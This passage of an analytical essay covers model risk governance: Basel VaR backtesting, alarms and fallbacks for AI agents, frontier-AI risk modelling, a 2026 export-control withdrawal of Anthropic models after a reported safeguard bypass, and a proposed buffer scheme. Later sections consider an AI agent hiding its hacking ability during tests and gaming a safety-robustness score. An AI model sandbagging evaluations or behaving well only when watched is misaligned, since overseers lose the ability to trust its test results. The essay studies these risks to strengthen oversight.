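These are expected costs per image, including repairs and the failures that follow when a method misses a defect. The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds and the inspector is cheapest for defective ones, so the best choice depends on the defect rate. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid is cheapest overall when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound. For 1,000 welds of which 95% are sound, the hybrid would cost about £217,000 and the inspector £425,000. If only 80% are sound, the hybrid would cost £738,000 and the inspector £650,000. An approval should therefore state the defect rate it assumes, because a less careful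 welder could raise that rate enough that the approved method is no longer the cheapest.

The software classified 246 test images and passed none of the 60 welds with a lack of penetration as sound. Di Francesco and colleagues' statistical method still gives that error a 1 in 64 chance, because it starts as if each possible answer had already occurred once. At an average failure cost of about £97,500, this adds about £1,500 per image, enough to explain the whole gap between the hybrid and the inspector for these welds. The result therefore depends on an error that did not occur in the test. Under the rule of three, the error rate could be as high as 5%, which would roughly triple the added cost.

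Di Francesco and colleagues also calculate the value of further testing. For 100 images of welds with a lack of penetration, knowing the software's reliability perfectly would save at most £5,107, by leading to a better choice of method. If further testing would cost more than it could save, they consider the model risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

That stopping point is probably too lenient for British law. In the example with 95% sound welds, inspecting every image by hand would cost about £300 more per weld than the hybrid and prevent about £90 of expected failure costs. The hybrid is cheaper overall, but the law sets no fixed ratio, and just over three to one may not be grossly disproportionate, especially if a failure could kill someone. The method is still useful because the operator has to write down these figures, and a regulator can then question them.

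### Backtesting a 99% value at risk

Once a model is in use, backtesting is the most direct check on its forecasts. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sets out a simple version for trading models. Every quarter, the bank counts the days in the past year on which it lost more than its one-day 99% VaR. The rules call these days exceptions. If the model is accurate and the days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions in 250 trading days is

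C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

The average is 2.5. The Committee divided the possible counts into green, yellow and red zones, and set a capital multiplier that rises with the count. The last two columns compare an accurate model with one whose VaR covers only 98% of days.

| Zone | Exceptions | Multiplier | Chance if true coverage is 99% | Chance if true coverage is 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
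| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| Yellow | 5 | 3.40 | 6.7% | 17.7% |
| Yellow | 6 | 3.50 | 2.7% | 14.8% |
| Yellow | 7 | 3.65 | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| Yellow | 8 | 3.75 | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Yellow | 9 | 3.85 | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

The increases should roughly restore the missing capital. For example, five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage. On a normal curve, the 99% loss is 1.14 times the 98% loss, so a multiplier of three would need to rise to about 3.4.

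The table also shows how weak the test is. An accurate model leaves the green zone about 11% of the time, so over ten separate years it has about a two in three chance of at least one false alarm. A model with 98% coverage has twice as many exceptions as it should, yet it stays in the green zone about 44% of the time. If losses are normally distributed, its VaR is about 12% too low. Even if supervisors applied the multipliers every time, a bank using this model would hold about 4% less capital on average than a bank using an accurate one.

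More data would help. With 1,000 days of data and the zones redrawn by the same rule, the 98% model would stay in the green zone only about 10% of the time. But 1,000 trading days take four years, and both the model and the portfolio will probably have changed by then.

The Basel Committee knew about this weakness and dealt with it by putting the burden of proof on the bank. In the yellow zone, the multiplier rises unless the bank can show that its model is sound. The bank should explain each exception, since one caused by a position missing from the system is much more serious than one caused by bad luck. In the red zone, the increase is automatic and can be waived only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a sudden market upheaval that causes all ten exceptions.

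The count also doesn't reflect the size of the losses, so a bank with three exceptions stays in the green zone even if each loss was ten times its VaR. The Committee did tell supervisors to worry more about large exceptions.

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the current international standard, keeps the same zones but calls the middle one amber. Capital now depends on expected shortfall, and the multiplier runs from 1.5 to 2, so the largest penalty is still an increase of one third. A day without a VaR or profit figure counts as an exception, which stops a bank from improving its record by losing data.

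Each trading desk must also pass its own test. If a desk has more than 12 exceptions to its 99% VaR in a year, or more than 30 to its 97.5% VaR, it must move to the standardised approach. The limit of 12 is lenient. A desk whose 99% VaR covers only 96% of days has four times as many exceptions as it should, but would stay within it in about 80% of years.

### Alarms that don't need large losses

Like the US proposal of March 2026, the Basel rules require a bank to compare the daily profit or loss from a desk's risk model with that from the bank's pricing models. Both sets of results use the positions held at the end of the previous day, so new trades don't affect the comparison. The bank ranks 250 days from worst to best in each set and calculates the correlation between the ranks. It also finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which are the shares of days with results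 below each possible value. A desk is green if the correlation is above 0.80 and the gap is below 0.09. It is red if the correlation is below 0.70 or the gap is above 0.12.

The test needs both measures because ranking alone would miss a risk model that halves every profit and loss. Such a model ranks the days perfectly, but if the results follow a normal curve, the gap is about 0.16 and the desk is red. If the model instead understates every result by 20%, the gap is only about 0.05, so the desk would usually be green. Every trading day provides data for this test, so it doesn't depend on rare losses. But it checks only whether the risk model values the desk's positions properly, not whether the model forecasts tomorrow's market well.

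Overrides are another source of evidence, if the bank records how often staff override a model and how their decisions turn out. Suppose loan officers approve 200 applicants whom the model would reject, and the model predicts that 20 of them will default. If only 8 default, the officers are probably using information that the model leaves out. If 35 default, the bank should restrict the overrides. Overrides in the other direction are harder to judge, because when officers reject someone the model would approve, the bank never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. It can partly fill this gap by approving a small random sample of those applicants, with a cap on the size of each loan.

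Drift in the data can set off an alarm before anyone defaults. A common measure is the population stability index, which groups applicants and adds up the following over all the groups:

(share now − share then) × ln(share now / share then)

If self-employed applicants rise from 10% of the total to 25%, and everyone else falls from 90% to 75%, the index is 0.16. Lenders often investigate when the index exceeds 0.1 and act when it exceeds 0.25. But the index can't detect a change in how applicants behave, so it stays at zero if the same mix of people starts defaulting twice as often.

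A bank can find unreviewed changes by automatically comparing a digital fingerprint of the running code and settings with that of the approved version. The bank should allow no differences, because even a change meant as an improvement may contain an error, as JPMorgan's new VaR model did. The 2011 guidance recommends testing the old and new versions against the same actual outcomes before switching. If the new version doesn't do better, the developers need to keep working on it.

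This table shows how a hypothetical bank assigns each alarm. The triggers in the first two rows come from the Basel rules, and the bank chose the others.

| Alarm | Trigger | Who must act | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses beyond VaR | 5 exceptions in 250 days | Head of market risk, who reports to the supervisor | Higher multiplier, or the standardised approach if the model is fundamentally unsound |
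| Profit comparison | Correlation below 0.70 or gap above 0.12 | Head of market risk | Standardised approach for that desk |
| Overrides | Staff override 10% of decisions, or their overrides clearly beat the model | The model's owner | A second loan officer reviews every borderline case |
| Data drift | Index above 0.25 | Head of validation | The model handles only familiar types of applicant, and staff assess the rest |
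| Unreviewed change | Any difference from the approved version | Technology manager on duty | The last approved version |

Each row should name one person, with a deputy, because a committee may not meet for a week. That person must be able to restrict the model without asking the business that profits from it. The 2011 guidance gave control staff this authority, but the 2026 version doesn't mention it.

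### AI agents that change between reviews

Periodic validation relies on a model behaving the same way until the next review, which is a poor assumption for an AI agent that its vendor updates every week or that keeps learning in use. If a bank reviews a weekly-updated agent once a year, 51 of its 52 versions get no review. Suppose the agent sends 5,000 payments a day, and an update just after the review raises its error rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. It will make about 1,800 wrong payments before the next review instead of about 18.

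In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) argue that most governance at investment firms still relies on this assumption. They examined the regulatory filings of 100 of the largest US money managers. Of the 75 that disclosed using AI, only 24 disclosed a formal policy for governing it, though others may have policies they didn't mention.

One proposal is to monitor how strongly an agent's decisions respond to costs, and compare this with its response when the firm validated it. In a simulation, a trading agent began to react six times as strongly to trading costs, while a hard limit still capped the size of its positions. A firm that could rerun the agent's decisions with different costs detected the change after 7 periods, while a firm that could only watch its actual decisions needed 55, or about eleven weeks if each period is a trading day.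 Rerunning is faster because only the cost changes, so other influences cancel out. A firm should therefore negotiate this access before signing a contract with a vendor.

The evidence for this monitor is limited because the data came from a simulation. The method also assumes the agent minimises a cost function of a particular mathematical form. That assumption suits a trading system better than an agent that reads invoices and sometimes pays the wrong company. The monitor compares the agent's current behaviour with its behaviour at validation, so it can't detect a fault that was already present then.

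Aldridge and Krawciw also recommend an automatic stop that relies on signals inside the AI system rather than the confidence it reports. This is a sensible precaution, because fraudsters can test a reported score by varying their transactions until one gets through, but they can't see the internal signals. However, many banks can't see these signals either, because the vendor runs the system.

Any alarm may come too late if the agent's actions are irreversible. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, conclude that only prevention reduces the risk of irreversible harm, and that monitoring cannot replace it. They are Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, and they describe the paper as preliminary. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that nobody can intervene before the irreversible action, but a bank can often make intervention possible.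 For example, it can hold every first payment to a new account for a day so that staff can cancel the wrong ones. The paper is therefore most useful as advice to design systems in which agents cannot take irreversible actions, or can take them only after a delay.

Nagaraj and Lee also want banks to depend less on any one underlying AI model. Their numbers are only illustrative and don't measure the shared risk. A supervisor can still start by asking banks which AI model each agent uses.

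The most practical remedy is to approve one version at a time. The bank would keep the approved version running and test the new one on the same payments without letting it send any. After two weeks without errors, the bank would have 70,000 trials, enough to put the error rate below about 1 in 23,000. The bank would have to skip some weekly updates, and the vendor would have to keep the old version available. An agent that learns continuously has no separate versions, so the bank should turn off learning during use, or save copies at fixed intervals and test those.

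### Why withdrawal fails without a fallback

An alarm is useful only if the bank can afford to act on it. Suppose the payment agent's written trigger is an error rate of 0.5%, or 25 wrong payments a day, and each one costs the bank $1,000, for a total of $25,000 a day. The bank has no other way to send payments, so stopping the agent would delay all 5,000 daily payments at a cost of $20 each, or $100,000 a day.

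| | Daily cost of stopping the agent | Error rate at which stopping becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| No fallback | $100,000 | 2% |
| Older software and trained staff ready | $10,000 | 0.2% |

Once the trigger for withdrawing the agent is met, a bank without a fallback loses $25,000 a day by keeping the agent running and $100,000 a day by withdrawing it. The manager in charge will probably ask for more data and keep it running. If the bank has a fallback that costs $10,000 a day, stopping the agent is cheaper than running it, so the same manager has good reason to stop it. The fallback therefore affects when the bank withdraws the agent more than the written trigger does.

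The right fallback depends on the task. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that a trading agent can simply stop opening new positions. A fraud-detection agent has no such neutral option, because blocking every payment harms honest customers and approving every payment helps criminals. Aldridge and Krawciw recommend sending doubtful cases to people. But if an alarm sends 1,000 cases a day to a team that can review 200, 5,600 cases will be waiting after a week. The bank should decide in advance which cases go first and what happens to the rest.

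In June 2026, customers of the AI company Anthropic lost access without warning to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and needed a fallback. The US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to them. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the order arrived on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that day and restored them on 1 July, so a fallback had to last 19 days. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that the withdrawal frustrated customers in the cybersecurity and technology industries.

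Fortune (2026) reported that the company's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. A customer that had already tested Opus 4.8 on its own work could switch to it with some confidence, but others would have had to find out over a weekend whether their instructions and software still worked with it. Fable 5 had been on general release for less than a week, so many customers probably did not yet depend on it, and the same order a year later could have done much more damage.

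In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC advised banks to have contingency plans in case a vendor's model became unavailable. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies left this advice out of the 2026 guidance, although more banks now rent models that a vendor can switch off remotely.

The bank should test its fallback plan regularly, because staff forget procedures and old software stops working with new systems. Every month, it should switch to the fallback for a few hours, using real payments, and record how many the fallback handles. A dozen successful drills a year are too few to prove that the fallback is reliable, so the drills are mainly useful for finding faults. The fallback should also not depend on the same vendor, data or building as the agent.

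The plan also needs a rule for when a withdrawn model can be used again. Under the Basel rules, a trading desk that fails the profit comparison can use its model again only after it has returned to the green zone and met the limits on exceptions for the past 12 months. A similar rule for the payment agent would stop a manager from restoring it after one good week.

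## Applying the procedure to frontier AI

A developer that wants to release a frontier AI system faces much the same decisions as a bank with a new risk model, but has far less evidence to base them on. There is no record of AI-enabled catastrophes to count, and developers seldom estimate how likely one is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. These thresholds don't account for how many people would try to misuse the system or how good their targets' defences are. Nuclear and aviation regulators instead set limits on the harm itself. In Britain, for example, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per nuclear plant per year counts as unacceptable.

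Many developers also judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline such as a competitor's latest system. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can rise unnoticed when the baseline keeps moving. If ten successive releases each add 10% to the risk of the one before, the last is about 2.6 times as risky as the original baseline.

### Risk models for frontier AI

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) used a workshop with 22 experts to examine two leading ways of estimating the risk directly. Several people who developed these methods worked on the paper, which makes its frank account of the methods' weaknesses more convincing.

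One method, by Murray and colleagues, starts from a scenario, such as criminals using AI to send ransomware to small companies. Researchers break the scenario down into the number of attempts per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. They use past attacks to estimate these numbers without AI, then ask experts how much a system with a given benchmark score would change each one. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and combines them to give a range for the annual damage. Barrett and colleagues used this method to build nine risk models of cyberattacks. In these models, AI made attacks worse in different ways, including by making harder attacks possible and by letting less skilled people take part.

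The other method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable has a probability for every combination of its causes. The network can include defences, and a regulator could use it to judge whether a risk has passed the threshold for an audit or a pause. But the arrows can't form a loop, so a basic network can't represent attackers and defenders reacting to each other. It also needs many probabilities, since ten yes-or-no causes have 1,024 combinations.

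Both methods lack good data. Benchmarks can show that a system has an ability, but not how often people would use that ability to cause harm. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part in an attack. Estimates of how well attackers would do without AI will also get worse as fewer attackers work without it.

Researchers therefore rely on expert judgment, but few people understand both AI and, say, attacks on power grids. Some have tried using language models as simulated experts. Jackson and colleagues report that the results can correlate strongly with human estimates, but correlation doesn't establish accuracy, since a simulated expert that always gave a tenth of the true risk would correlate perfectly with the truth. Asking AI systems to estimate the dangers of AI systems is also circular.

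The experts disagreed about how detailed a risk model should be. More detail can capture more of what matters, but it also requires more guesses, including guesses about how the inputs are correlated. Five inputs have 10 pairs that could be correlated, and ten inputs have 45. Most current models avoid estimating these correlations by assuming that their inputs are independent. Jackson and colleagues say this assumption is rarely justified, because a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

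Validation is the hardest problem, because the disasters these models describe haven't happened. Researchers can still test parts of a model, for example by giving novice hackers an AI system, measuring how much better they do on a set challenge, and comparing the result with the experts' estimate. Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models and having more confidence when their results agree. Agreement helps only if the models have different errors, and the rating agencies' CDO models show how easily several models can have the same error.

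A risk model also covers only the scenarios its builders chose, so its total may be closer to a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can still help a developer decide which safeguard to build first, but deciding whether a system is safe enough to release requires an upper bound.

### A hypothetical release

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants to release an AI agent that can write and run code. It estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that the agent enables a cyberattack on an industrial plant that kills more than 50 people, which is one of the thresholds for catastrophic risk in California's frontier AI law. The estimate comes from a scenario model:

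| Input | Developer's estimate |
|---|---|
| Groups per year that try such an attack with the agent | 2 |
| Chance that a group gets past the agent's safeguards | 5% |
| Chance that it then breaks into the plant's control network | 10% |
| Chance that it disables the safety equipment | 2% |
| Chance that more than 50 people die before staff can intervene | 5% |

The oversight body has set a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year, so the developer appears well within it. The agent still gets a full review because the depth of review depends on how many people could die, not on the developer's estimate.

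The developer's earlier agents have been on sale for three years without such an attack, but that record is compatible with an annual chance as high as 63%. To support an annual chance of 1 in 100,000 from the record alone, the developer would need about 300,000 years without an attack. The claim therefore rests almost entirely on the risk model, which the reviewers go through step by step.

| Step | What the reviewers find | Chance per year |
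|---|---|---|
| Developer's estimate | | 1 in 100,000 |
| Data | Incident reports support one attempt a year instead of two | 1 in 200,000 |
| Design | The last three inputs all depend on how good the agent is at hacking | 1 in 16,000 |
| Independent review | Outside testers get past the safeguards in 15% of attempts | 1 in 5,300 |
| Stress test | The agent may have recognised the tests and held back, so the chance that it is a strong hacker is 30% instead of 10% | 1 in 1,800 |
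| Adjustment | The scenario covers only about a third of the risk from such attacks | 1 in 590 |

The design step makes the biggest difference. The reviewers think there is a 10% chance that the agent is a strong hacker, which would make each of the last three inputs five times the developer's estimate. If it isn't, each is about 44% below that estimate, so the averages stay the same. But the three inputs are multiplied together, so a strong hacker makes the risk 125 times the developer's estimate. Even at a 10% chance, that case accounts for nearly all of the risk.

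The stress test is the weakest step because nobody can measure how likely it is that the agent hid its hacking ability. With the other corrections in place, the risk falls below the limit only if the chance that the agent is a strong hacker is less than about 1.6%. Reviewers can't justify an estimate that low for a system that may recognise when it is being tested.

The oversight body handles this with a fixed override rather than a bigger margin on the estimate, because the reviewers have no good way to choose the margin's size. The override treats the agent as a strong hacker, which puts the risk at about 1 in 180 per year. Better safeguards alone could bring the risk within the limit only if they stopped all but about 1 group in 375. To show that they did, testers would need more than 1,100 failed attempts in a row, each a campaign by a skilled team that could last for weeks.

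Restricting access is more practical. The body lets the developer offer the agent's hacking functions only to vetted security teams. If that reduces attempts from one a year to one in a hundred years, the risk falls to about 1 in 18,000. The size of this reduction is another guess, but the body can check the customer list and look for stolen accounts, whereas it can't check for a hidden ability. The restriction also prevents a small hospital that isn't on the list from using the agent to find flaws in its own software.

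The approval covers one version of the agent and expires after 90 days. The body will withdraw it sooner if someone steals an account or finds a way past the safeguards that works for many kinds of attack. The developer must keep the previous version running as a fallback. The body must also consider other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. If it allowed a risk of 1 in 10,000 for each of five dangers, the total could reach about 1 in 2,000. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often give no method for adding up different risks, or only imply one.

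### Safety margins in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers that sign it must decide in advance how much risk they will accept and leave a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin should allow for changes after the assessment, such as new abilities; weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that miss some of a system's abilities; and safeguards that people get around or turn off.

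These categories resemble those in the European Banking Authority's margin of conservatism. A bank adds its margin to an estimate, but an AI developer often has only a capability threshold, so it must lower the threshold instead. Suppose a developer plans to add stronger safeguards once a system can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks. It expects better tools to add 8 percentage points after release, and thinks its tests may understate the system's ability by 6 points. It should then lower the threshold to 36%, so a system that scores 38% already needs the stronger safeguards.

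The Code does not specify how large the safety margin should be. It also allows developers to express a risk in words such as "moderate", and nobody can check whether a margin added to a word is big enough. Jackson and colleagues add that the Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave out the safety margin. A regulator could quickly improve this by asking developers for the threshold before and after the margin, with a reason for each point of difference.

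### Precautionary safeguards

Developers have sometimes taken precautions before their tests showed that a system was dangerous. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the third level of safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had not established that the system needed them, but it could no longer rule out, as it had for its earlier systems, that the new one could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It added automatic filters for a narrow range of weapons-related requests and made the system's weights, the numbers it learned in training, harder to steal. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

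This rightly puts the burden of proof on showing that a system is safe. These developers added protection because they couldn't show that, whereas *Columbia*'s managers waited for proof of danger. The added protection is a milder form of the override in the hypothetical release. The main weakness is that the developer runs the tests, decides what counts as ruling out a danger, and can rewrite the policy.

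According to Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), early versions of Anthropic's policy included commitments to pause or halt, but version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced them with Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. Version 3.3 took effect in May 2026. A published report gives outsiders more to examine, but a commitment to stop at a stated point is easier to enforce.

Ziosi and colleagues describe Meta's thresholds as tripwires that lead to decisions such as not releasing a system, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's trigger specific sets of safeguards. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also use safety cases for some risks. These are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They can't rule out dangers nobody thought of, so they work best for mature technologies with well-understood failures.

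Precaution also depends on how well the safeguards work. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on systems from seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. Partly because such attacks succeed, developers have also started to restrict access. AP reported that in June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 widely but tightly limited access to the more capable Mythos 5 because of fears about hacking.

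### The US framework and the June 2026 withdrawal

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before release. The order created no licensing requirement, and Just Security argues that it could not lawfully have done so without authority from an existing or new act of Congress.

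Ten days later, the Commerce Department cited national security and used an existing power to impose the export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it couldn't reliably tell in real time which customers were foreign nationals.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had used a prompt to get past the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public systems,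 including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It argued that withdrawing systems on these grounds would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

Most of what outsiders know about the dispute comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the report. Anthropic's comparison with other systems is an argument about marginal risk. It gives good reason to doubt that the withdrawal made anyone much safer, but by the same argument, a steady rise in risk would be acceptable as long as competitors kept pace. The government may also have had secret evidence that justified acting before it could explain why.

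On 26 June the department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), and four days later it lifted the controls. Anthropic's fix was a new filter that, by its account in Free Press Journal, blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times against a filter that blocked exactly 99% would still have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The filter therefore needs monitoring that catches people who keep trying, which is one reason Anthropic gives for keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic also says a Commerce Department centre tested both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong", which, if true, makes the original order harder to explain.

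The order was a fast and binding conservative override, but it was poorly explained. By Anthropic's account, the government had given the company only verbal evidence of the problem when the order took effect. Basing the order on nationality also fit the reported problem poorly, because an American could use the same prompt. A trigger published in advance, like the two in the hypothetical approval, would have let Anthropic and its customers prepare.

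Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Anthropic promised to look for and report security risks, and to work with the government on how to release future systems. The department reserved the right to restore the controls if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

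Critics from different camps concluded that the voluntary framework is licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued this in June. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* agrees, and adds that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Their case is strong, because a developer that refuses to take part knows the government can force its product off the market within hours. The secrecy is harder to defend than the power itself, because outsiders can't tell which tests an AI system must pass, whereas banks know which recession the Federal Reserve will test them against.

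### A scheme of buffers for AI

Some researchers want to copy bank regulation more directly. In July 2026, Mehta proposed a scheme based on Basel III, the international bank rules written after the 2008 crisis. It would cover the systems that developers use internally, which are often more capable than the ones they sell and subject to fewer rules. Developers would report dangerous findings to a government office, which would pass them to specialist teams. Three scores would determine how tightly a developer had to control each system.

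One score, effective compute-at-risk, estimates how much damage a misbehaving system could do:

C × A × R

C is the amount of computing used to train the system. A is its autonomy and R is its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A second score counts the hours that people have spent attacking the system in tests, with less weight for testers who work for the developer or have limited access. The last score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the system behaves safely under pressure. Mehta applies them to an invented research agent:

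| Score | Research agent | Strictest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute-at-risk | 3.15 × 10^25 on best estimates, 6.4 × 10^25 on cautious ones | Applies from 5 × 10^25 |
| Weighted testing hours | 588, from 1,680 actual hours | At least 1,000 |
| Alignment robustness | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

The scheme uses the cautious estimate, so the agent goes into the strictest tier and fails both of that tier's requirements. It loses permission to change production software until an independent audit, and the developer can't give it more users or tools. The cautious estimate is high partly because the developer disclosed too little about the agent's tools. The scheme rightly sets stricter requirements for developers that hide information.

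The measure of autonomy has a serious flaw, though, because Mehta scores each system relative to the most autonomous one in the industry. If a competitor builds an agent twice as autonomous as the current leader, the research agent's autonomy score halves. Its cautious compute-at-risk falls to 3.2 × 10^25 and it leaves the strictest tier, although nothing about it has changed. Mehta would also tighten the rules when the industry's total compute-at-risk rises quickly, but if every system became twice as autonomous, the scores would stay the same and the total would not reflect the increase. Other warning signs in the scheme might reveal the increase, but measuring autonomy against a fixed reference system would be simpler.

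Testing hours are also easy to inflate. An hour of work by the developer's own testers counts as 0.3 hours, so they could meet the 1,000-hour requirement alone with about 3,300 hours of work, which two people could do in a year, even if they found nothing new. Mehta suggests giving less credit for repeated work. Faults that testers find and developers fix would be better evidence than hours.

Mehta expects companies to game the scores and proposes a remedy modelled on the output floor. Developers would have to publish both their own compute-at-risk figure and one calculated from standard tables, so that anyone could see the gap. Mehta also says the scores are unproven and may seem more rigorous than they are, and wants to try them in exercises before anyone relies on them.

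### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Banks have decades of data on defaults, whereas AI developers have no catastrophes to learn from. But banks don't have enough data on once-in-1,000-years losses either, and their regulators still found ways to require capital. For operational risk, regulators did this by replacing banks' own models with a cruder formula, which still drew on real losses. This precedent therefore supports fixed limits on what an AI system can do more than a precise-looking ratio. Small trials can supply some of the missing data, especially on how much AI helps novices.

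A deeper problem is that AI has nothing like capital. Nagaraj and Lee point out that capital works because bank losses are in money, a dollar of capital covers a dollar of loss from any source, and money can compensate for the loss. But a leak of medical records and a wrong payment have no common unit, staff who review payments can't undo a leak, and no reserve can reverse a death. Mehta concedes that AI also has no equivalent of a central bank that can lend in an emergency.

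Mandatory audits and delays could discourage risk before any loss occurs, as capital requirements do by making shareholders put up more money for riskier assets. But audits and delays wouldn't absorb any harm if they failed. A bank that needs $8 million in capital and holds $12 million can absorb an extra $4 million in losses, whereas a developer that does 50% more testing than required may still miss the one fault that matters. A better model for AI is a physical barrier like the containment building at Three Mile Island. For an AI agent, that means withholding permissions it doesn't need and delaying irreversible actions.

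Frontier AI also has only a few developers, and they use similar methods. A bank supervisor can compare dozens of banks' estimates for the same borrower and question the lowest, but five AI developers that rely on the same benchmarks may all make the same error. Agents built on the same AI system can also fail together. If a fault in the system has a 1% chance of disabling every agent built on it, the chance that they all fail at once is at least 1%, whether ten or a thousand companies use it.

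With so few developers, however, a regulator could examine each one closely, which no bank supervisor can do. It could also see patterns that no single developer sees, such as the same trick defeating two companies' safeguards in one week. Mehta's reporting office would look for these patterns, and for shared training data, cloud providers and software tools. This monitoring may be the most useful part of the scheme, and it doesn't depend on the three scores.

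The last difference is that an AI system may act strategically. Banks and carmakers have gamed their regulators too, and the regulators responded with surprise inspections, standard formulas and tests in ordinary use. These methods should help with AI, but they worked partly because supervisors could question the people involved and punish them. A supervisor can't rely on an AI system to answer honestly, and the developer would pay any fine.

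Mehta's robustness score is especially vulnerable to this problem. A system that recognised the tests could behave perfectly, score close to 1 and be given looser controls. A regulator could fix this by using the score only to tighten controls, never to loosen them. Before giving a system more freedom, the regulator would need evidence beyond the system's influence, such as proof that it has no access to the accounts or machines it could misuse.
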